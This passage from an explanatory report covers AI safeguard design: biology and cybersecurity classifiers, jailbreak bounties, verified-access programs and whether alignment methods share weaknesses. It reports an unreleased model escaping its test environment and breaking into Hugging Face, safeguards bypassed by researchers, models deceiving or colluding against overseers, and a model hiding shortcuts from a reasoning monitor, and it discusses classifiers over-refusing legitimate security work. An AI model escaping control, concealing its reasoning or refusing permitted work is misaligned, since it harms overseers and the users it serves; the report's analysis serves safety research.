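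In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained it. In its tests, this cut blocked biology requests by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should now mostly get through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but fewer refusals are a clear improvement only if misses did not rise. Comparing the old and new classifiers at the same miss rate would show whether the new one is better, for the same reason that Cunningham and colleagues held the refusal rate constant.

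Anthropic also reduced the harm from each false alarm. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology but can still answer. For a student with a simple question, this is much better than a refusal. If a weaker answer is a tenth as bad as none, the company can accept ten times as many false alarms for the same protection. A professional biologist benefits much less, because they need the stronger model's abilities.

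Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (September 1, 2026) says that the model has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Vetted scientists can use the same underlying model with fewer restrictions under the name Mythos 5.1. The classifiers are one of several layers of protection, which also include bounties, searches for leaked attack methods, and measures against theft of the model.

The bounties have had mixed results. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since May 2025, but that fixing the ones it learned of privately had taken longer than it hoped. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) concludes from the company's August report that the UK government's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

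An automated system has since outperformed the bounty hunters, according to an October update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The update compares the system with people who attacked three generations of biology classifiers between April and September 2026. On eight questions for each generation, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 cases and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties ran for weeks or months. This suggests that the human tests in January understated what a well-equipped attacker could do, though it does not establish how much dangerous detail the attacks extracted. The system should also help Anthropic find weaknesses sooner.

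The most serious known gap required no attack. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the classifiers did not run on traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people, often poorly vetted by outside vendors, had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that might have revealed the problem.

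Anthropic later had another model search the conversations. Staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that came from neither Anthropic's own teams nor deliberate testing, and a sample from the tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse. But the company said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown gaps existed, and it raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low."

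This was a correlated failure, since one setting disabled two layers regardless of what the request said. Comparing scores would not have revealed it, and a probe and a classifier can complement each other only on traffic that reaches them. The 2025 prototype had a similar but much smaller flaw, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues recommend testing the whole system as deployed.

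## Cybersecurity safeguards and the legitimate users they block

Anthropic's weapons classifiers refuse only about 0.05% of real requests, probably in part because few people have a legitimate reason to ask about weapons. Legitimate requests are more common in computer security. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their own systems, and a tester needs the same exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) as a criminal. As AI models became much better at this work in 2026, developers tightened their cybersecurity safeguards, and security professionals complained that these interfered with their work.

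### The complaint from Talos

In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, called this problem the "safety penalty", meaning the time a security team loses when a model refuses legitimate work, such as untangling disguised malware. Talos argues that the newest models combine stronger cyber abilities with tighter safeguards, so refusals increasingly affect the models defenders most want to use.

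Talos gives no refusal rate, describes no test, and relies mainly on one incident. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, and switching to another one delayed the response. A refusal during an emergency can do harm, but one case doesn't show how often this happens. The incident also partly supports safeguards, because OpenAI had removed them for the test and believes, based on later testing, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in.

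Cisco has a commercial interest in models that refuse less. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* lists it among the security companies that may build OpenAI's cyber abilities into their own products, which would be more useful with fewer refusals. This interest is a good reason to want figures, but the complaint shouldn't be dismissed, because people outside Cisco have made it too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models.

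Matt Suiche, a security researcher, complained in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 treats a request for secure code as cybersecurity work and hands it to a weaker model. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO, a trade magazine, that the same thing happened to his routine work on incident response and forensics. Both described early experience with a new model, and neither said how many requests were affected.

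### What the developers block

Anthropic has published the most detail about where it draws the line. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, theft of data, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until it can limit access to trusted users |
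| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, incident response, taking malware apart | Allow |

Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block any request that doesn't look clearly safe, even if it is probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier may then reach only the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected this to frustrate users.

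Fable 5's safeguards soon became stricter still. On June 12, the US government placed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic took the model offline for everyone and trained a new classifier, which blocks the researchers' method more than 99% of the time but also flags more routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic said several weaker models could find the same flaws, so the new classifier seems to have prevented little harm in exchange for the additional false refusals, though it may have helped get the model back online.

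When a classifier flags a cybersecurity request to Fable 5 or Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers also check files and search results, so a malware sample that an analyst uploads could presumably trigger the switch. Opus 4.8 may also refuse. Companies that connect their own software to Claude have to set up the switch themselves, or flagged requests get no answer. Talos wrote that every refusal sends an analyst back to doing the work by hand. This overstates the effect on people who use Claude's own apps, but it could be true of a security team whose software lacks the switch.

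A false alarm at OpenAI can have worse consequences, since losing a model for days during a break-in would be far worse than getting one answer from a weaker model. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers companies that connect their own software to its models, suspicious traffic above a certain threshold can lead to a temporary loss of access. If a company doesn't label its traffic by user, everyone there may lose access. If it does, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. A company that can't wait out the seven-day limit can appeal to support. OpenAI acknowledges that the checks may flag legitimate security work and expects them to affect only a small portion of traffic, but gives no figure.

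According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its newer GPT-6 Astra model can also refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from people the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

Google reserves its specialist cyber models for approved organizations. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the conditions for using them but doesn't cover what happens when someone sends a suspicious request to an ordinary Gemini model.

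### The missing false refusal rate

None of these announcements or help pages gives the share of legitimate security requests that a safeguard blocks. The figures the companies do give measure other things.

CSO reports that Anthropic put the share of Fable 5 sessions that fall back to a weaker model at under 5%. This figure covers all users and subjects, including biology, and it includes requests that the classifiers were right to stop. Like the overall refusal rate of the weapons classifiers, it could be low even if a small group bears a heavy burden.

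Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, reports that the newer model's cybersecurity safeguards intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but interventions can include correct blocks as well as false ones. Part of the drop came from a decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, which reduces the number of blocks without making the classifier more accurate. Without the original rate, we can't tell how many false refusals remain.

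Under its billing rules, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has produced any output, but only in the categories where its false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. It lists these as biology, distillation (copying a model's abilities) and the development of advanced language models. Cybersecurity is not on the list, so the cybersecurity classifiers presumably have a higher false positive rate than the classifiers for those three categories.

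Stricter behavior can also come from the model itself, not just from separate classifiers. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity test cases in Claude Code, but also refused more harmless ones.

One small, anonymous outside study from June 2026, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave the model 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test. The safeguards blocked none of the 15 questions on computer security but all 15 on high-school biology. With so few questions, the true block rate for computer security could still be around 20%, and textbook questions are very different from an analyst's work. But the result makes it less likely that the classifier simply reacts to security vocabulary.

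### Classifier error and dual-use knowledge

Legitimate users get refusals for two reasons. In a classifier error, the safeguard wrongly flags a harmless request as dangerous. In a dual-use refusal, it correctly flags a request for knowledge that serves both attack and defense. A better classifier can reduce classifier errors but not dual-use refusals, which result from the developer's decision to withhold that knowledge.

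Lee's experience looks like classifier error, because Anthropic lists incident response as benign. Malware analysis is less clear, because Anthropic lists it as benign too, but the October version of the *Cyber Verification Program* warns that the classifiers may interrupt it and invites professionals to apply for wider access. Either the classifiers often make mistakes on this work, or Anthropic has changed its policy since the summer.

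Legitimate requests blocked by the safety margin should count as errors, even though Anthropic sets the margin on purpose. Anthropic needs a wide margin because its classifiers can't tell which requests near the line are harmful. With a more accurate classifier, it could narrow the margin and still catch as many attacks.

Such an improvement would not help a penetration tester who asks Fable 5 for an exploit. Anthropic explains that legitimate and harmful uses of high-risk techniques differ in who is doing the work and whether they have permission. Requests often include neither fact, and an attacker can claim to have permission.

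OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows that removing a filter can make little difference when the model itself refuses. It reports how often OpenAI's models completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login.

| Model and safeguards | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters | 2.0% |
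| GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained to refuse less | 95.0% |

Without any filters, Sol still failed to complete 98% of these requests, so the filters could add almost no further failures. OpenAI had to train a different model to get a different result. But the test covered only advanced requests. Removing the filters may help much more with everyday work such as investigating a break-in, for which OpenAI recommends the unfiltered version. The 98.5% figure is not a false refusal rate, because attackers could use the answers to many of these requests to do harm.

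Talos advises security teams to measure how often models refuse their requests. Sorting the refusals by cause would make that measurement more useful. A team whose refusals are mostly errors should report them to the developer or try another product. If most are dual-use refusals, a better classifier won't help, and the team needs some way to prove who it is.

### Wider access for verified professionals

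All three companies now run programs that do this. Anthropic's has three tiers, which the current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

| Tier | Work it opens up | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Organizations, for up to 75 people | Two weeks, but currently longer |
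| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 people | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access must prove their identity with a government document and describe their security work. Red Team Access requires more. A testing firm can qualify with a professional accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly cataloged flaw. A smaller firm without either needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services, and evidence of recent work.

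In every tier, Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. The safeguards on biology also stay the same, and customers must normally let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. The classifiers may still block work that an approved user's tier allows.

OpenAI's Daybreak program accepts organizations and individuals. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around general models such as Sol, but not the refusals trained into the models themselves. Daybreak Red provides the specialist models and requires separate approval. OpenAI checks users' identities, monitors their activity and restricts what they may use the models for.

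Google's Fairwind Program is open only to organizations. It gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms, and has more than 650 partners, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). Google DeepMind checks each applicant's security history and ethical record. Members may use the models for authorized attack simulation, reverse engineering and malware analysis, but only their internal security teams may access them.

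Checking identity can work where a better classifier can't. Suppose, as an invented example, that 950 professionals and 50 criminals ask for the same exploit in the same words. A classifier that sees only the words must either refuse all 950 professionals or help all 50 criminals. If an identity-checking program enrolls 80% of the professionals and mistakenly admits 2% of the criminals, it refuses 190 professionals and helps one criminal. For a similar reason, doctors choose which patients should stay on two drugs.

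None of the program pages gives either percentage, so nobody outside the companies can tell how close the real programs come to this. There is some evidence that wider access is useful. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, which Google then fixed. OpenAI also argues, plausibly, that defenders need such tools before attackers have them. But The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* rightly points out that this is hard to test, because nobody can prove that defenders got access at the right moment.

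### Excluded researchers and stolen accounts

The most common objection is that the programs favor large organizations. Independent researchers who find flaws for a reward can get Anthropic's Defense Access, but not the tier that covers writing exploits, regardless of skill. A small consultancy needs separate approval to use its access for client work, which may be its whole business. Anthropic may also reject an organization because of the laws where it operates, or because it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. In July, TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had not published its selection criteria. Google has since named its priority groups, but a small firm outside them still has little idea whether it would be accepted.

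The review can also take too long. Two days is quick, but a company that discovers a break-in before enrolling may need help within hours.

Anthropic's main reply is that people can benefit from a powerful model without using it directly. The company argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the risk is much lower when users receive only a finished product, such as a patch or an alert, because they can't steer the model toward an attack. Its code scanner, Claude Security, works this way. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Similarly, Flynn notes that any Google Cloud customer can use Google's CodeMender tool with the company's publicly available models.

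These measures should help people who mainly need their software fixed, but they do little for an independent researcher who has to show that a flaw is exploitable before a company will take it seriously. Claude Security is available only on Anthropic's Enterprise plans, and the first credits will go out as a small number of larger grants. OpenAI answers this objection better because it is willing to consider individuals, though it has not said how many it approves.

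The opposite worry is that a criminal could steal an approved account, or an approved employee could misuse one. Either would be worse than an ordinary miss, because the person could send many requests with several safeguards already switched off. The companies have mostly responded with stronger account security. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September 1. From December 15, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins even for Defense Access, and it will ban long-lived access keys, which a thief could keep using.

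These rules should make accounts much harder to steal, but they can't stop a dishonest employee who logs in normally. To guard against that, the companies depend on monitoring, limits on the number of users and, in Anthropic's higher tiers, a requirement that employers run background checks. None of the program pages includes a count of approved accounts that have been stolen or misused.

A model with fewer safeguards poses some additional risk even to an honest user. OpenAI acknowledges that people may misuse such a model and that the model itself may misbehave, as one did in the Hugging Face incident. The company therefore urges Daybreak customers to keep these models away from sensitive systems and the open internet, and to turn on an automatic review that can block destructive actions before they happen. Unlike a filter on requests, this review can let a tester get an exploit and still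 stop the model from using it on the wrong computer.

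## Whether different alignment methods share the same weaknesses

Most of the safeguards in the last four sections check what goes into a model or what comes out of it. Alignment methods are meant to make the model itself safe, so that it behaves well even when nobody is checking. Developers hope to combine several of these methods too, but hardly anyone has measured how often they fail together. In a theoretical analysis from October 2025, Dung and Mai asked what conditions would defeat each of seven alignment techniques. They concluded that the techniques that are easiest to use share almost all of their weaknesses.

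### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

The seven techniques range from standard practice to proposals that nobody has built at full scale:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behavior more likely.
- AI feedback: another AI does the rating, following a written set of principles.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model ends up better than its teacher.
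- Debate: two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns in a model's activations that match concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress them.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AIs can do, those AIs learn from the combined result, and the cycle repeats.
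- Scientist AI: a proposed system would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They consider seven:

- Safety tax: developers can't or won't accept what the technique costs them in performance or money.
- Capability jumps: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves very suddenly.
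- Early deception: models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Collusion: AI systems work together against the people overseeing them.
- Emergent misalignment: narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly, as happened when researchers trained models to write insecure code.
- Hard evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Bad generalization: a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

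Dung and Mai judged each of the 49 combinations by reasoning about how the technique works, using published experiments where they could. For example, collusion between AIs can't undermine human feedback because no second AI takes part, but extreme capability can because people can't rate claims they are unable to assess. Other judgments rely on analogy. They don't know whether the models in the insecure-code experiments had been trained with AI feedback, but they count that technique as vulnerable because it changes a model in much the same way as human feedback does.

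### Which techniques overlap

"Yes" in this table means that Dung and Mai consider the technique exposed to the failure mode.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
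| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six weaknesses, and human feedback has five of them. This makes sense because all three adjust an already trained model using ratings or examples from a supervisor. The last three techniques in the table have only one or two definite weaknesses each. Bad generalization affects every technique except Scientist AI.

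Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering, because each resists most of the failure modes that defeat the other. In the table, the only definite weakness the two methods share is bad generalization. But failure modes can occur together. Two debaters that collude against the judge are presumably also being deceptive. Collusion defeats debate and deception can defeat representation engineering, so a single event could defeat both.

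Some of the table's entries are also questionable. Dung and Mai write in their discussion that AIs working on different parts of a task in iterated amplification may deceive or collude, but the table lists neither as a weakness. Counting both would give the technique four weaknesses instead of two. They also count capability jumps as a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table is unclear on this. They expect representation engineering to work on models of any ability, which seems optimistic because they also say it might fail if dangerous behavior has no stable pattern in the activations.

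The analysis leaves out monitoring, safety testing and access controls. Dung and Mai consider these promising additions because they work very differently from the seven techniques. The overlap in the table is therefore a reason for concern about relying on training alone, but a weaker one when a company also monitors its models.

### Why the table does not give a probability

In Dung and Mai's example of ten techniques that each fail one time in ten, the chance that all ten fail together ranges from one in ten billion to one in ten, depending on how correlated the failures are. We can't tell from their table where real techniques fall in this range, because it records only whether a condition might make a technique fail.

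Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 20% chance that models learn to deceive early in training. If they do, each of the ten techniques has an even chance of failing, independently of the others. If they don't, nothing fails. Each technique then fails 10% of the time, and all ten fail together with probability

0.2 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.0002

or about one time in 5,000. Now suppose that deception has only a 10% chance of emerging but always defeats every technique. Each technique still fails 10% of the time, but all ten now fail together one time in ten. A table like Dung and Mai's would look the same in both cases.

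Layering techniques that share a failure mode can therefore help a lot or not at all. The table is still useful for choosing what to study, since techniques that fail under different conditions are better candidates for layering.

### The safety tax

The safety tax differs from the other six failure modes because the technique may work perfectly but go unused, like an effective drug that a patient has stopped taking. Dung and Mai give the example of never building AI more capable than that of 2010. This would prevent a catastrophe, but the benefits of better AI are so large that many developers would ignore the rule.

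Dung and Mai treat developers' unwillingness to accept the drawbacks of alignment techniques as a general failure mode because it can rule out very different techniques at once. Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to divide up every task. The two have little in common technically, but a company afraid of falling behind its competitors would reject both. It would be left with the less demanding techniques, whose weaknesses overlap the most. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue the more demanding ones, and that political action could make developers more willing to accept the drawbacks.

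Researchers have measured one part of the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to 2021 work on an "alignment tax". In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They trained one such model on 1,000 examples of safe responses to harmful questions. One set of examples had short, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal, and the other had long reasoning.

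| Stage | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful questions answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model lost more than it had gained from reasoning training. The longer examples lowered its score by 7 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers. For another model, they lowered the score on one test from 49.5% to 41.4% without reducing harmful answers.

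These are costs of a fairly crude recipe, and better training can probably avoid much of them. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax as

max(0, reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after it)

and try to bring it to zero. At each training step, they calculate which change to the model would improve safety and which would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. It is as if reasoning improved toward the north and the safety step pointed southeast, and they kept only the eastward part. The mathematical guarantee is approximate and holds best for small steps. But Sun and colleagues report better safety, fewer needless refusals and no loss of general reasoning in models with between 1.5 billion and 671 billion parameters.

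Results like this could make the tax on ordinary training quite small. They would reduce it much less for Scientist AI or iterated amplification, where the tax comes from building a different kind of system or from human labor. Developers already bear some tax. OpenAI monitors its GPT-6 Astra model for misaligned behavior whenever outside customers have it use tools, and describes the computing cost as significant.

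### Why companies want layers

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that no single measure is likely to make AI safe. OpenAI says it borrows its layered approach from aerospace, nuclear power and self-driving cars, where an accident happens only if every protection fails. It believes each safeguard has different strengths and gaps, so using several makes a failure less likely to get through. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) similarly predicts that safety won't come from one brilliant idea.

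*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's two lines of defense against misalignment. The first is training intended to produce an aligned model. Because the researchers expect some flaws to remain in practice, the second is to limit the model's access and monitor it constantly, as if it were an employee who might be disloyal. For detecting misuse, they recommend combining probes, classifiers, general-purpose language models and human reviewers, because these have "somewhat decorrelated failure modes." They acknowledge that the research they cite on combining such techniques had not quantified the benefit. Alotaibi and Ahmed, Luo and Han, and Yang have since measured it for some filters and judges, with very mixed results, but nobody has measured it for the two lines of defense.

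OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) offers some practical support for adding a second protection. It describes how monitored internal use of a new model revealed unwanted behavior that earlier tests had missed, which led the company to pause access and strengthen its safeguards. However, one case chosen by the company can't show how often a second protection catches what the first missed.

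The comparison with nuclear power and aerospace is weaker than it looks because an attacker or a misaligned AI, unlike a faulty part, might look for a way past every layer at once. Engineers in those industries also have long records of how often parts fail, while AI developers have very little data of that kind.

### The case for one strong protection

In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) argues against adding layers automatically. OscarD accepts the usual advantages of layering, which are that extra spending on any one layer eventually brings less benefit, different threats may need different defenses, and even a weak layer can delay an attacker or raise an alarm. But money and researchers are limited, so adding layers can make each one weaker.

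Two weaker safeguards can be worse than one stronger one if they tend to miss the same cases. Suppose the same budget buys either one safeguard that misses 3% of harmful cases or two that each miss 10%. Together, the two miss a fraction 0.01 + 0.09ρ of harmful cases, where ρ is the correlation between their misses, so the pair is better only if ρ is below about 0.22. Yang's rule set and an AI judge would meet that condition, but the Claude judges Haiku and Opus, whose correlation is 0.43, would not.

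Extra layers of protection are less worthwhile against a capable adversary. OscarD argues that no number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs would stop a government hacking team that knows an undiscovered software flaw. Each additional weak layer barely hinders an attacker above a certain level of skill. The six weaker safeguards stacked around Vicuna are a modest example, since 57% of attacks still got through. For a superhuman AI, OscarD would much prefer one strong, fairly simple argument that it is aligned, with steps people can check, to several weaker and vaguer ones.

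The essay also warns that more parts make a system harder to understand and can interfere with one another. Google has since had a clear case of such interference. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Training had damaged the evidence that a monitor would use, a danger Shah and colleagues had warned of a year earlier. The lesson is to combine layers carefully, keeping training separate from monitoring, rather than to give one up.

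The main difficulty with OscarD's alternative is that the strong protection may not exist. Shah and colleagues say that researchers are far from understanding a model well enough to certify that all its outputs are safe. They also point out that someone with full access to an image classifier can still fool it easily, after a decade of work and more than 9,000 papers. OscarD concedes that strong arguments are hard to find and that even a convincing one may contain a hidden flaw.

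Companies are right to use layers for today's models, especially against ordinary misuse and a model's own mistakes. OscarD's argument gets stronger as the adversary gets more capable. If a company ever has to defend against an AI that is better than its staff at finding weaknesses, a long list of safeguards will be poor evidence of safety unless at least one of them would hold on its own.

### Turning the judgments into measurements

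An easy first step would be to have several groups of researchers separately fill in Dung and Mai's table, using probabilities instead of yes and no. Wide disagreement between the groups would suggest that the table depends heavily on who fills it in.

Experiments could do much better. Researchers could make four copies of one model and train one with the first technique, one with the second, one with both and one with neither. Doctors could not ethically run the equivalent trial of aspirin and clopidogrel. The experiment would also have an advantage over a drug trial, because researchers could test all four copies on the same cases and count those on which both techniques fail.

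Google DeepMind's interpretability team took versions of two Gemini models that had not had any safety training and gave them only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. On a range of safety tests, they scored much like the finished models, which had also gone through further stages such as reinforcement learning. The later stages therefore seem to have added little on these tests, although the team cautions that this may not apply to other models. A fine-tuned model and its finished counterpart could also have similar average scores but fail on different cases.

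Dung and Mai cite an experiment that comes closer to measuring a joint failure. Researchers gave a model a hidden behavior that appeared only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. Even combined, human feedback, fine-tuning on good answers and training against attacks could fail to remove it. Shah and colleagues recommend building more models with deliberate flaws like this, so that researchers can create one of the seven conditions, such as early deception, and see which techniques still work. They also advise keeping the people who attack a system separate from those who build its protections, so that the two groups don't share blind spots.

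Even good experiments would leave much unknown. If a stack never fails in n independent tests, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate on such tests is below about 3/n. Establishing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and establishing one below one in ten billion takes about 30 billion. A deceptive model might also behave well because it recognizes a test, so testing can share a weakness with the training it is supposed to check. And neither a frontier model trained with iterated amplification nor a full Scientist AI exists yet to test.
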